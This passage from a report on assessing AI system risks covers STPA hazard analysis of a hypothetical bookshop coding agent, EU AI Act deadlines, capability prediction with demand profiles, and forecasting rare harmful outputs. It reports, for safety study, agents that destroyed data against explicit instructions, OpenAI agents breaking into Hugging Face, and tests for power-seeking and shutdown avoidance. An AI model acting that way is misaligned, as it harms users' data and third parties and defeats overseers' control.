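The analysis so far shows that these actions would be dangerous, but not why anyone would take them. For the deletion in the first row, one causal scenario begins a week earlier. A programmer investigating a complaint changed the project's settings so that the address labelled "test" led to the live database, and forgot to change them back. The agent now runs a test and then, as instructed, issues the command to delete the test records. Its process model is wrong because the label is wrong, and no feedback corrects it. The test database holds copies of real records, so query results look much the same in both databases, and the agent's credential works for both. The approval screen shows the programmer the deletion command but not the database it will reach, and the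 programmer, who has approved the same command 40 times before, approves it again.

No part of this system has broken down. The FMEA row above blamed the model, which might have led the company to look for a better one, but a better model that relied on the same label could have made the same mistake. The scenario leads instead to requirements for the whole system:

1. The credential that the agent uses for tests must not work on the live database.
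2. A program outside the model must look up which database a deletion command will reach, and block the command if it is the live one.
3. The approval screen must show the name of the database and the number of records at stake.

The other unsafe actions add two more:

4. The host must keep backups that no credential within the agent's reach can delete, and the company must practise restoring them.
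5. No copy of the customer data may leave the company until a separate program has confirmed that it contains no names or addresses.

Engineers can test each requirement. For the second, they could set up a dummy database to stand in for the live one, label it "test", give the agent a cleanup task and see whether the program blocks the deletion. The example is partly based on a real incident, in which Bruno Lemos lost a production database after a project's test address had pointed to it, so it is not evidence that STPA would have predicted a real incident.

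Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend that the model propose actions and a mechanism outside it authorise them. They would let low-risk actions run automatically, ask a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and require independent verification for high-risk ones. Sorting actions by risk matters because a person who confirms everything soon stops reading, as the bookshop's programmer did.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turns requirements of this kind into rules that a computer can enforce. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, the agent moves a work meeting to make room, and its email to colleagues reveals the reason. The researchers derived two rules from what each affected person would value, such as privacy. The agent must exclude from an email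 any information that is private from its recipient, and it must email every attendee immediately after each change to an event.

Doshi and colleagues then built a mathematical model of the agent and its tools, and used software to search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The software quickly found a leak when the model didn't include the rules. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is a stronger guarantee than a test on a few hundred conversations, but it covers only the mathematical model. In a real product, the rules would also depend on private information being labelled correctly. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built a working version, and they limited the approach to agents with a narrow task because precise requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose agent.

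### What analysts found, and whether anyone checked

Mylius applied STPA to a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Korbak and colleagues had already published a sketch of a safety case for it. Mylius found causes of harm that the sketch had not made explicit, many of them in the organisation rather than the software. For example, security staff might lack the authority to shut down a system when managers want results, or nobody might check that a safety function had worked. Korbak and colleagues had not intended their sketch to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it was a fairly easy test of STPA. Mylius also acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

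Rismani and colleagues studied three real projects: a sepsis warning for premature babies in the Netherlands, an automatic insulin system in Canada, and the use of image generators to draw storyboards. Rismani, the lead author, carried out the analyses. For the sepsis warning, the information came from a published paper and one meeting with a developer. For the insulin system, it came from monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months, and for the image generators, it came from eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

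The analyses found hazards in how people and systems interact, which testing the model alone would miss. If a hospital required doctors to follow the sepsis warning, a tool meant to advise them would in effect control them. Developers often had no way to report problems to the people who had assembled their data. An update or a new use could also make the safeguards designed for an earlier version inadequate. Standard STPA does not usually consider this because it assumes that a system's abilities are fixed.

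Rismani and colleagues listed as one unsafe action that a data team might choose the wrong clinical variables as inputs. Epic's first sepsis model had a closely related fault, because its inputs included doctors' own orders. But researchers had criticised Epic's model three years before this analysis came out, so the match does not count as a prediction. Rismani and colleagues checked their hazards against the literature and with experts, which can show that the hazards are plausible but not that they occur.

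In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined an imagined robot maker that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. Four people spent 12 weeks playing the company's experts and decision-makers. They could not justify using the agent as first planned, so they had the company pay for more controls and evidence before deciding whether to deploy it. When they compared their safety case with guidance on disloyal employees, they noticed that the case did not cover the possibility of the agent influencing staff or helping a malicious person reach confidential data. The paper also proposes applying HAZOP guidewords to every claim and assumption in a safety case. The team designed tests of this sort for decision-makers but did not run them.

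None of these studies followed a system into use to compare the listed hazards with what went wrong. The closest check that Mylius cites is from outside AI, a pilot at Google published by Falzone and Thomas in 2021. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service and found defects whose discovery at the design stage "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is a good result for a small effort, although the estimate was made with hindsight.

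A fair test of a hazard analysis would use the same measures as a test of sepsis alerts: the share of incidents it predicted (sensitivity) and the share of its predictions that came true. Suppose an analyst lists 200 unsafe actions before release, ten incidents follow, and eight of them each match a different item on the list. The sensitivity is 80%, but only 4% of the listed actions occurred. The 4% figure by itself would not prove that the list was padded, since the developer may have fixed many of the faults on it.

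Long lists are also the reason to use AI in the analysis. Mylius argues that STPA suits this because it divides the work into small steps that a person can check. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA, and finds hazards in the tool. For instance, the tool might email a report while errors remain unresolved, or someone might alter its conclusions by tampering with the description of the system. A developer who relied on such a tool without checking its work could assume the search was thorough because the table was long and tidy.

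### Random failures, design faults and intent

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for AI. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Khlaaf argues that both methods assume that parts fail at random, at measured rates. Software fails systematically, because a design fault causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise, until someone changes the design. Examining the parts can also miss behaviour that appears only when they work together.

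The bookshop shows what can go wrong with the arithmetic. Suppose that a fault tree has the company losing its orders only if the agent sends a wrong deletion command, which it does in one of 1,000 tasks, and the programmer approves it, which happens with one wrong command in 100. If the two errors are independent, the probability per task is

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

If the wrong label in the settings misleads both the agent and the programmer, the programmer will approve nearly every such command, and the probability will be a hundred times higher, close to 1/1,000. An engineer can add a shared cause to a fault tree only if they think of it.

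*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) in effect answers part of this objection with AI-FMEA, a broader version of the method. It covers failures that can originate in data, models, tools, people or management, and the analyst links each one to warning signs and controls. The table would list unclear rules about whom to alert alongside a model that invents facts. This addresses the complaint that FMEA covers only technical parts, but it doesn't supply the missing rates.

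Another reply is that systematic failures can have rates too. The wrong label causes a deletion every time, but programmers mislabel databases only occasionally, and someone could count how often. The rate would hold only for a particular version of the system and mixture of uses, so the developer would have to measure it under those conditions instead of taking it from a handbook.

Khlaaf proposes defining an operating domain for each use of a general-purpose model and assessing the risks of each use separately. Aviation authorities likewise certify particular aircraft designs rather than aircraft in general. Within each domain, Khlaaf would rank hazards by multiplying probability by severity. But Khlaaf also concedes that nobody can quantify AI's novel failures the way engineers quantify failures of other equipment, so this ranking has the same problem with scoring likelihood. STPA, which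 Khlaaf recommends as an additional method, avoids the problem by not scoring likelihood. An analyst using it can therefore rank unsafe actions by how bad the loss would be, but not by how often to expect it. Mylius considers expert judgement perhaps the best available guide where data are sparse and the possible harm is severe.

Khlaaf also objects to the idea that an AI system is safe if it is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend or what people value. Doing what was intended is a system requirement, as getting passengers to their destination is for a driverless car. Safety means not harming people or their surroundings, and an intended action can itself cause harm. If the bookshop's owner told the agent to delete all orders more than a year old, but the law required the company to keep them for longer, a perfectly obedient agent would cause the loss. Similarly, Epic's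 first sepsis model was of little use at Michigan because it did much of what its developers had trained it to do.

This is a good argument against treating alignment as sufficient for safety. Khlaaf also says that alignment should not count as part of safety, which is harder to accept. The agents at Replit and PocketOS destroyed data against explicit instructions, so an agent that reliably did what its users intended would not have caused either loss. The bookshop's requirements are useful either way, because a credential that cannot delete live orders protects them from both a disobedient agent and a foolish instruction.

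### What the law and public commitments require

The EU's AI Act requires providers to assess the risks of systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 9, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. The provider must also evaluate the risks that may arise under reasonably foreseeable misuse, adopt measures against these risks, and test the system before release. After release, the provider must continue this work, taking account of what it learns from the system in use.

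The article does not prescribe FMEA, HAZOP or STPA. STPA fits the duty well in one respect, because it treats people as part of the system. It is reasonably foreseeable that a programmer will approve a familiar command without reading it, and the analyst can record this behaviour in the STPA diagram.

As of December 2026 this duty does not yet apply. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation postponed it by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems in eight listed areas, including recruitment and education. For most other high-risk systems, such as AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, accordingly says that the Act will take full effect in 2028. The duty has not changed. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo,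 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only gives the EU more time. Companies could use the extra time to begin their hazard analysis while design changes are still cheap.

An ordinary coding agent for a bookshop would usually fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk classes. The developer of the underlying model may have a separate duty, in force since August 2025, to assess and reduce systemic risks from the most capable general-purpose models. But that duty covers large-scale risks, and one company's lost orders would hardly count. The Act might therefore not require an Article 9 analysis of the harm such an agent is most likely to cause.

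Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made voluntary commitments to the White House. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives the deadlines they agreed in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up its own team and engage an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce internal controls. These include controls that keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

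Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the labs' commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish. As reported, the commitments also do not specify a method of hazard analysis. Mylius found in 2025 that the developers' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. An outside auditor can check each step of a systematic analysis, from a loss to the unsafe action that could cause it and the requirement that prevents that action. With only the minutes of a workshop, the auditor can see which dangers the participants discussed but has little means of finding those they missed.

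## Predicting which tasks a system can handle

A hazard analysis of the bookshop's agent can show that misreading a label would be dangerous, but not how likely the agent is to misread one. The same is true of errors on any new task. A deployer who could estimate beforehand whether a system would succeed at a task could give unsuitable tasks to a person or a different model.

### Why an average score is not enough

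Developers usually report a model's competence as its average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 79.8% on questions from an American mathematics competition. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, point out that this average doesn't show how likely the model is to answer a particular question correctly. Predicting 79.8% for every question, easy or hard, doesn't separate likely successes from likely failures, so the AUC, which measures that separation, is 0.5, the same as guessing.

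A system's average score on one test is also a poor guide to its score on another, even when both are meant to test the same ability. In mathematical reasoning, a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but 61.8% on the easy part of the harder OlymMATH set and 13.3% on its hard part. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) similarly found that a model's results on some prediction tasks gave little assurance about its results on others in the same field.

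A benchmark's name can also be misleading. Zhou and colleagues found that MedCalcBench, which is meant to test medical calculation, mainly tests whether a model can pick out the relevant details from the information it receives.

### Demand profiles and ability profiles

Zhou and colleagues rate every question on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Ratings run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10^(l − 1) can solve a question at level l, so nearly everyone can solve one at level 1 and about one in 1,000 can solve one at level 4. A question's 18 ratings make up its demand profile.

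The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, a collection they call ADeLe. They then ran 15 language models on the questions. For each model and scale, they plotted the success rate against the level of demand, using only questions with no higher demand on any other scale, and fitted a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences. Adding harder questions to the test would lower the model's average score but should barely change its ability. A model's 18 abilities form its ability profile.

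An invented example with two scales shows how the profiles work together. The bookshop is considering a chatbot for three jobs. The chatbot has an ability of 4 in reasoning and 2 in legal knowledge. Suppose that its chance of success depends only on the scale where it is weakest relative to the job:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(2g)),

where g is the demand minus the ability on that scale.

| Job | Reasoning demand | Legal demand | g | Chance of success |
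|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the prices in an order | 1 | 0 | −2 | 98% |
| Plan a van's route around 12 fixed delivery times | 4 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Decide whether a customer abroad may return a signed book | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2% |

The chatbot's average is 50%, but the shop could reasonably give it the first job and should keep it away from the third. The shop can also use the profiles to predict the effect of an improvement. If the chatbot's reasoning ability rose to 5, its chance of planning the route correctly would rise to 88%, but its chance of answering the legal question correctly would stay the same. The rule assumes that good reasoning can't make up for missing legal knowledge, which won't be true of every task.

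Comparing abilities with demands explains the scores of the model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Its ability was 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K question has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, well below the model's abilities. Questions in the hard part of OlymMATH have demands of around 4, close to the model's abilities, and sometimes 5, which exceeds them.

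### Assessor models

An assessor is a model that predicts whether another model will succeed. Researchers train it on questions the other model has already attempted and the results of those attempts. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate assessor for each of the 15 models. Each assessor was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were the 18 ratings and a number for how hard the answer is to guess.

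They compared it with two assessors that used the text of the question. One was a random forest that received embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the words. The other was a small Llama model they trained further for this purpose. The 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues gives the AUCs, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Basis of the prediction | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
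|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Llama model trained on the text | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Embeddings of the text | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Average score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings were no better than the Llama assessor, although training took four seconds on an ordinary processor instead of 300 hours on a graphics chip. They did better on unfamiliar material, which matters more to someone considering a new use. On new benchmarks, their predicted probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the Llama assessor.

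An AUC of 0.747 means the assessor ranks a random failure above a random success about one time in four. That is accurate enough to help choose between models, but not to justify leaving an important answer unchecked. The results were worse for models that reason at length before answering, as the leading models now do. For OpenAI's o1, the AUC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the decline to a shortage of very hard questions and expect a more varied collection to help, but they have not yet shown this.

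Microsoft, one of the organisations involved, describes the method in its summary *ADeLe* as about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and the largest Llama. This may be a loose description of the AUCs for these two models on familiar tasks, which were 0.88 and 0.87, but an AUC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of predictions are correct.

A model could also estimate its own chance of being wrong. In one method, the user asks the same question several times and measures how much the answers vary in meaning. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time would look certain by this measure. In another method, developers train the model to output a special marker when it does not know the answer. Zhou and colleagues note that such methods require running the model and often require access to its internal workings, and that earlier research found them no better than external assessors.

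*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) begins to refine the scales by replacing the rule of thumb for difficulty with people's recorded success rates, which a language model helps adjust to represent the world's population. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that developers have released much more powerful models and agents since its first version in March 2025. It is therefore uncertain how well the published accuracy figures apply to those systems.

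### Reliability on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a strong model always succeeds at easy tasks, as a demand profile might suggest. It uses 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved the original.

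They put each question to 18 models six times, without tools such as web search. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They then calculated how often a model would be right on all four questions in a family, with four tries at each. The same five averaged 86% on this stricter measure, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. In every family, each of the five could get at least one try right, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether.

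Small differences between models grow when the models must succeed repeatedly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind when all 16 tries had to be right.

These figures do not show how often the models fail in everyday use, because the researchers selected questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly on one attempt, which is below the best models' single-attempt scores. Nobody tested whether people would be right 16 times in a row.

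Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to reduce them. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its score on the stricter measure fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. A deployer could therefore reduce some errors by letting the model reason for longer, but this would probably help less with a job such as reading labels in photographs.

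### How errors compound

An agent's task often consists of many steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. If each step succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that all n steps succeed is

P = rⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 50-step task without an error in about 36% of its attempts (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). To reach 90% for the whole task, it would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

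Errors are not independent when they have a common cause, such as the wrong label in the bookshop's settings. Suppose the agent makes errors only when a label is wrong, which happens in 2% of tasks, and the wrong label then spoils every step. Each step is still 98% reliable, but the agent completes 98% of its tasks without an error instead of 36%. The real figure can also be lower than the formula predicts, for example if the agent becomes less reliable as a task goes on and the tester measured only the early steps.

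The formula also treats every error as final. If the agent noticed and repaired half of its errors, the failure rate per step would fall to 1% and the chance of success would rise to 61%.

On the exam, GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its tries were independent, it would get all 16 right in only 70% of the question families, but it did so in 92.4%. This is because it failed a few questions almost every time and nearly always got the others right. Asking it again would therefore correct few of its mistakes.

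Failures on different questions in the same family were much closer to independent. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.5% chance of answering a question correctly in all four attempts. If failures on different questions were independent, its score for getting a whole family right would be 0.975⁴, or about 90%, which is close to the actual result. The 12 best models scored only 1.9 to 7.8 percentage points higher than independence would predict. A developer who has tested one version of a request therefore can't assume that the model will handle a slightly different one.

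Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. Fifteen of the 18 models failed one variant of a spatial reasoning question, although they made few errors on the other three questions in its family. Having a second model check the first is a common safeguard, but it is less effective when both tend to make the same mistakes. Similarly, a wrong label can mislead both the bookshop's agent and the programmer who approves its commands.

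A wrong answer may also come without any warning. Kelly and colleagues used a model to label the failed responses, and it found doubt or alternative answers in 39% of those from Anthropic's models, 14% of those from Google's and 7% of those from OpenAI's. They did not label correct responses, so these figures don't show whether expressing doubt is a useful sign of error.

### Competence and conduct

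Every ADeLe question had to have an objective answer that software could mark. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks that have several valid answers or require long passages of text, and the first version of their scales does not cover images. Only around 300 questions contributed to the ability estimates for understanding other people's minds. The method is therefore poorly suited to predicting whether a chatbot will give good advice to someone in distress, one of the uses at issue with GPT-4o.

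Using a model to produce the ratings saves a lot of work but creates another source of error. Five of the researchers rated 900 items from the collection for comparison, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. A much smaller model agreed less (0.74), and its ratings gave moderately worse predictions. The rater may also make the same mistakes as the model whose success it is helping to predict. In the exam, 8% of wrong answers came from models that solved a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading what the question said. A rater that overlooked the same detail could rate the question too low.

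The scales also tie difficulty to the share of people who can solve a question, but Kelly and colleagues found that people and models had trouble with different tasks. The models often miscounted objects, which people found easy, yet almost always got logical deduction right, which people did worst on. The researchers had chosen questions to expose models' weaknesses, so the difference may be smaller in ordinary use. It is still a reason to measure directly how hard a task is for models.

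These methods predict whether a system can do a task, not whether it will cause harm while doing it. OpenAI's agents needed considerable skill to break into Hugging Face, so a high predicted chance of success at hacking would have been a reason for more caution. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes measuring a system's propensities (its tendencies to behave in particular ways) as well as its abilities. A deployer needs both measurements, because an agent that can repair a database may also be inclined to delete one without asking.

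## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

The bookshop could tolerate a chatbot that gets one in 50 questions about delivery times wrong, but not one that reveals a customer's address in one of every 50,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations would have only a 2% chance of catching the address leak. Before release, a developer therefore has to estimate how common such failures are from tests in which nothing went wrong.

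### What a clean test rules out

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of the other uses. The chance that N tests all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ −log(0.05) / N ≈ 3/N,

where log is the natural logarithm, here and below. After 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.3%. The true rate may be much lower, but the result is compatible with 3,000 failures in a million uses. To bring the bound down to one failure in a million, the developer would need three million clean tests, and the bound would hold only if those tests resembled real use.

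Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine a model that is likely to comply wrongly with one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but a service handling ten billion would receive about 100. In 2025, ChatGPT's users sent more than ten billion messages a week.

### Elicitation probability

A test that records only whether the model failed discards information. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get thousands of refusals and then a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wrote the most likely word at every step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers instead sampled 10,000 answers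 to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, make forecasts using each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's response to that query shows the behaviour being studied. Two queries that each got one refusal look identical in an ordinary test, although p may be one in 100 for one and one in a billion for the other.

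Researchers can measure p, the probability that a query produces a bad response, by sampling many responses to the query and counting the bad ones. If they care about only one exact response, they can calculate p from the probability that the model assigns to each successive word, which takes much less computation. Much of the risk after release comes from the few queries with the highest p, so Jones and colleagues studied how the highest p grows with the number of queries.

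### A line through the highest scores

They first convert each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values approximately follows one of three types of distribution. The tail of one type, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line of this kind. Jones and colleagues use an analogy with how language models improve during training to explain why the scores might be of the Gumbel type. They do not prove it, so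 the case for the line depends mainly on how well it fits the data.

Now let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b,

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

The last line here has +b, as in Schwarzer and Niekum. Jones and colleagues print −b, which does not follow from the line before it.

To make a forecast, the researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. They then choose a larger n, calculate Q(n) and convert it back into a probability:

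p = e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

On such a line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In an invented example, a tester has measured p for 1,000 queries. The top 1% reach a p of 0.000001 and the top 0.1% reach 0.0001, so −log p has fallen by a third. The forecast assumes it will keep falling by a third each time n grows tenfold.

| One query in | −log p | p | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | Measured |
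| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 | Forecast |

If the tester had asked each of the 1,000 queries once, the model would almost certainly have passed every time. But the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to produce the behaviour about once in every 60 responses.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous subjects. For two released Claude models and the base models behind them, they measured the probability of one exact harmful answer to each query. They divided the queries into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate large sets of 10,000 to 90,000, which represented use after release. They then forecast the highest probability in the large set by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the small one. Their baseline fitted a normal distribution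 to all the test scores.

The average log error, measured in powers of ten, was 1.7 for the line and 2.4 for the baseline, which means forecasts were typically wrong by factors of about 50 and 250. The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but for larger tests, such as forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

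The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, although 72% of the forecasts had an error below 1. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 3,000. Many of these errors may not matter in practice, because the probabilities were tiny. Confusing one in a billion with one in a trillion is an error of three powers of ten, but a developer might release the model in either case.

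The researchers also forecast the share of queries whose p exceeds a threshold, using the probability of a single revealing word instead of a whole answer. In addition, they forecast the chance of at least one failure if the model responds once to each of n queries. This chance can be high even if every p is low, just as it can be over the many replies in a long conversation.

| Forecast | Average log error of the line | Average log error of the baseline |
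|---|---|---|
| Highest p | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

A real user would accept any useful answer, not just one exact wording. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled 100 to 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. When they forecast the highest p in large sets of up to 10,000 queries, the average log error was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest p in the test as the forecast would have given an error of 0.47, a factor of about 3. This is better evidence for the method than the main experiment, although the forecasts extrapolated less far.

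Underestimating the risk of a failure is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared ways of estimating very small probabilities in toy language models with one to four layers. Their own method was generally more accurate when they penalised both kinds of error about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when they penalised underestimates heavily. A developer should therefore decide how harmful each kind of error would be before choosing a method.

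### Power-seeking answers and red-teaming

Jones and colleagues also applied the method to ordinary business use, where nobody is trying to make the model misbehave. A company usually gives a chatbot a system prompt describing its job, and a few of these prompts may make bad behaviour more likely. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and education, and combined them with multiple-choice questions that tested whether the model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. In one question, a government agency asks for help, and the model must choose between shaping new policies and analysing data for existing ones. Here p is the probability that the model picks the undesirable option.

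The average error in forecasting the highest p was 0.05 for the line and 0.12 for the baseline. But a forecast is most useful when no system prompt in the test has made the undesirable option more likely than the other. The line had a smaller advantage in those cases, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18. When the researchers averaged the answers to ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it does when it can act freely.

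The forecasts can also guide red-teaming, in which testers search for prompts that make a model misbehave. A tester with a fixed budget could generate many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with a better one that costs 10 to 100 times as much. Jones and colleagues forecast which choice would find the more dangerous prompt in 223 such comparisons. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the two results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The overall improvement is modest, but a wrong choice matters little when the two models would have done about equally well.

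### Cheaper ways to measure small probabilities

The main practical obstacle is the cost of measuring p. If p is one in 10,000, a tester needs tens of thousands of responses to a single query to estimate it well. Angell and colleagues reduced this cost with importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers often, sampled from that version, and corrected for the difference:

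p ≈ (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ) / U(xᵢ).

Here k is the number of sampled responses, h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, and P and U are the probabilities that the original and unsafe models give to that response. Suppose 500 of 1,000 responses from the unsafe model are harmful, and the original model was 10,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate is then 0.5 × 1/10,000, or one in 20,000. In the paper's experiments, the method needed a twentieth to a tenth as many samples as direct counting, but it requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers often lack.

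Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also use an unsafe version, but blend it with the original in varying proportions. They measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, then extrapolate to the original model alone. The 30-fold reduction in the title is for distinguishing requests the model sometimes complies with from those it never complied with in 100,000 attempts. It does not measure how accurate the estimated rates are. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift the sampling towards unfinished responses that seem likely to end in the failure.

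Other researchers search across queries instead of responses. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses the finding that models' errors follow systematic patterns, so a tester can sample more heavily where errors are likely and then correct for the oversampling. For models with error rates of 0.01% to 0.1%, the standard error was about 1% of the estimated rate.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. The researchers keep the worst-scoring fraction of a set of prompts, generate similar prompts that score at least as badly, and repeat. If they kept a tenth at each of three stages and 20% of the last group crossed the danger threshold, the estimate would be 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000. They needed as few as 200 responses to estimate how often models write extremely long answers.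 The method also works on commercial models, such as GPT-5.4, that testers can reach only through an ordinary interface.

These methods produce many failures on purpose, whereas Jones and colleagues can forecast failures before any serious one has occurred. Schwarzer and Niekum note that provoking severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. Testers can usually contain the danger from a chatbot's text, but OpenAI's hacking test showed how an agent's failures can affect people outside the test.

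### Noise and rare kinds of input

A line through ten points is sensitive to chance. In the invented example, the figure for the top 0.1% comes from a single query out of 1,000. If that query had reached 0.00005 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for one query in 100,000 would have fallen from 0.017 to 0.006. Ten points give a steadier line than two, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which queries the test happens to include.

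*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how misleading a small sample can be. Zhou measured the toxicity of a model's responses and estimated how quickly high scores become rarer. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to the model's input seemed to change this estimate by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the change was only 0.009. The smaller sample had nevertheless passed a standard statistical check. Zhou used the top 100 scores, ten times as many as Jones and colleagues use, but also estimated the shape of the tail, which takes more data than assuming the shape and fitting a line.

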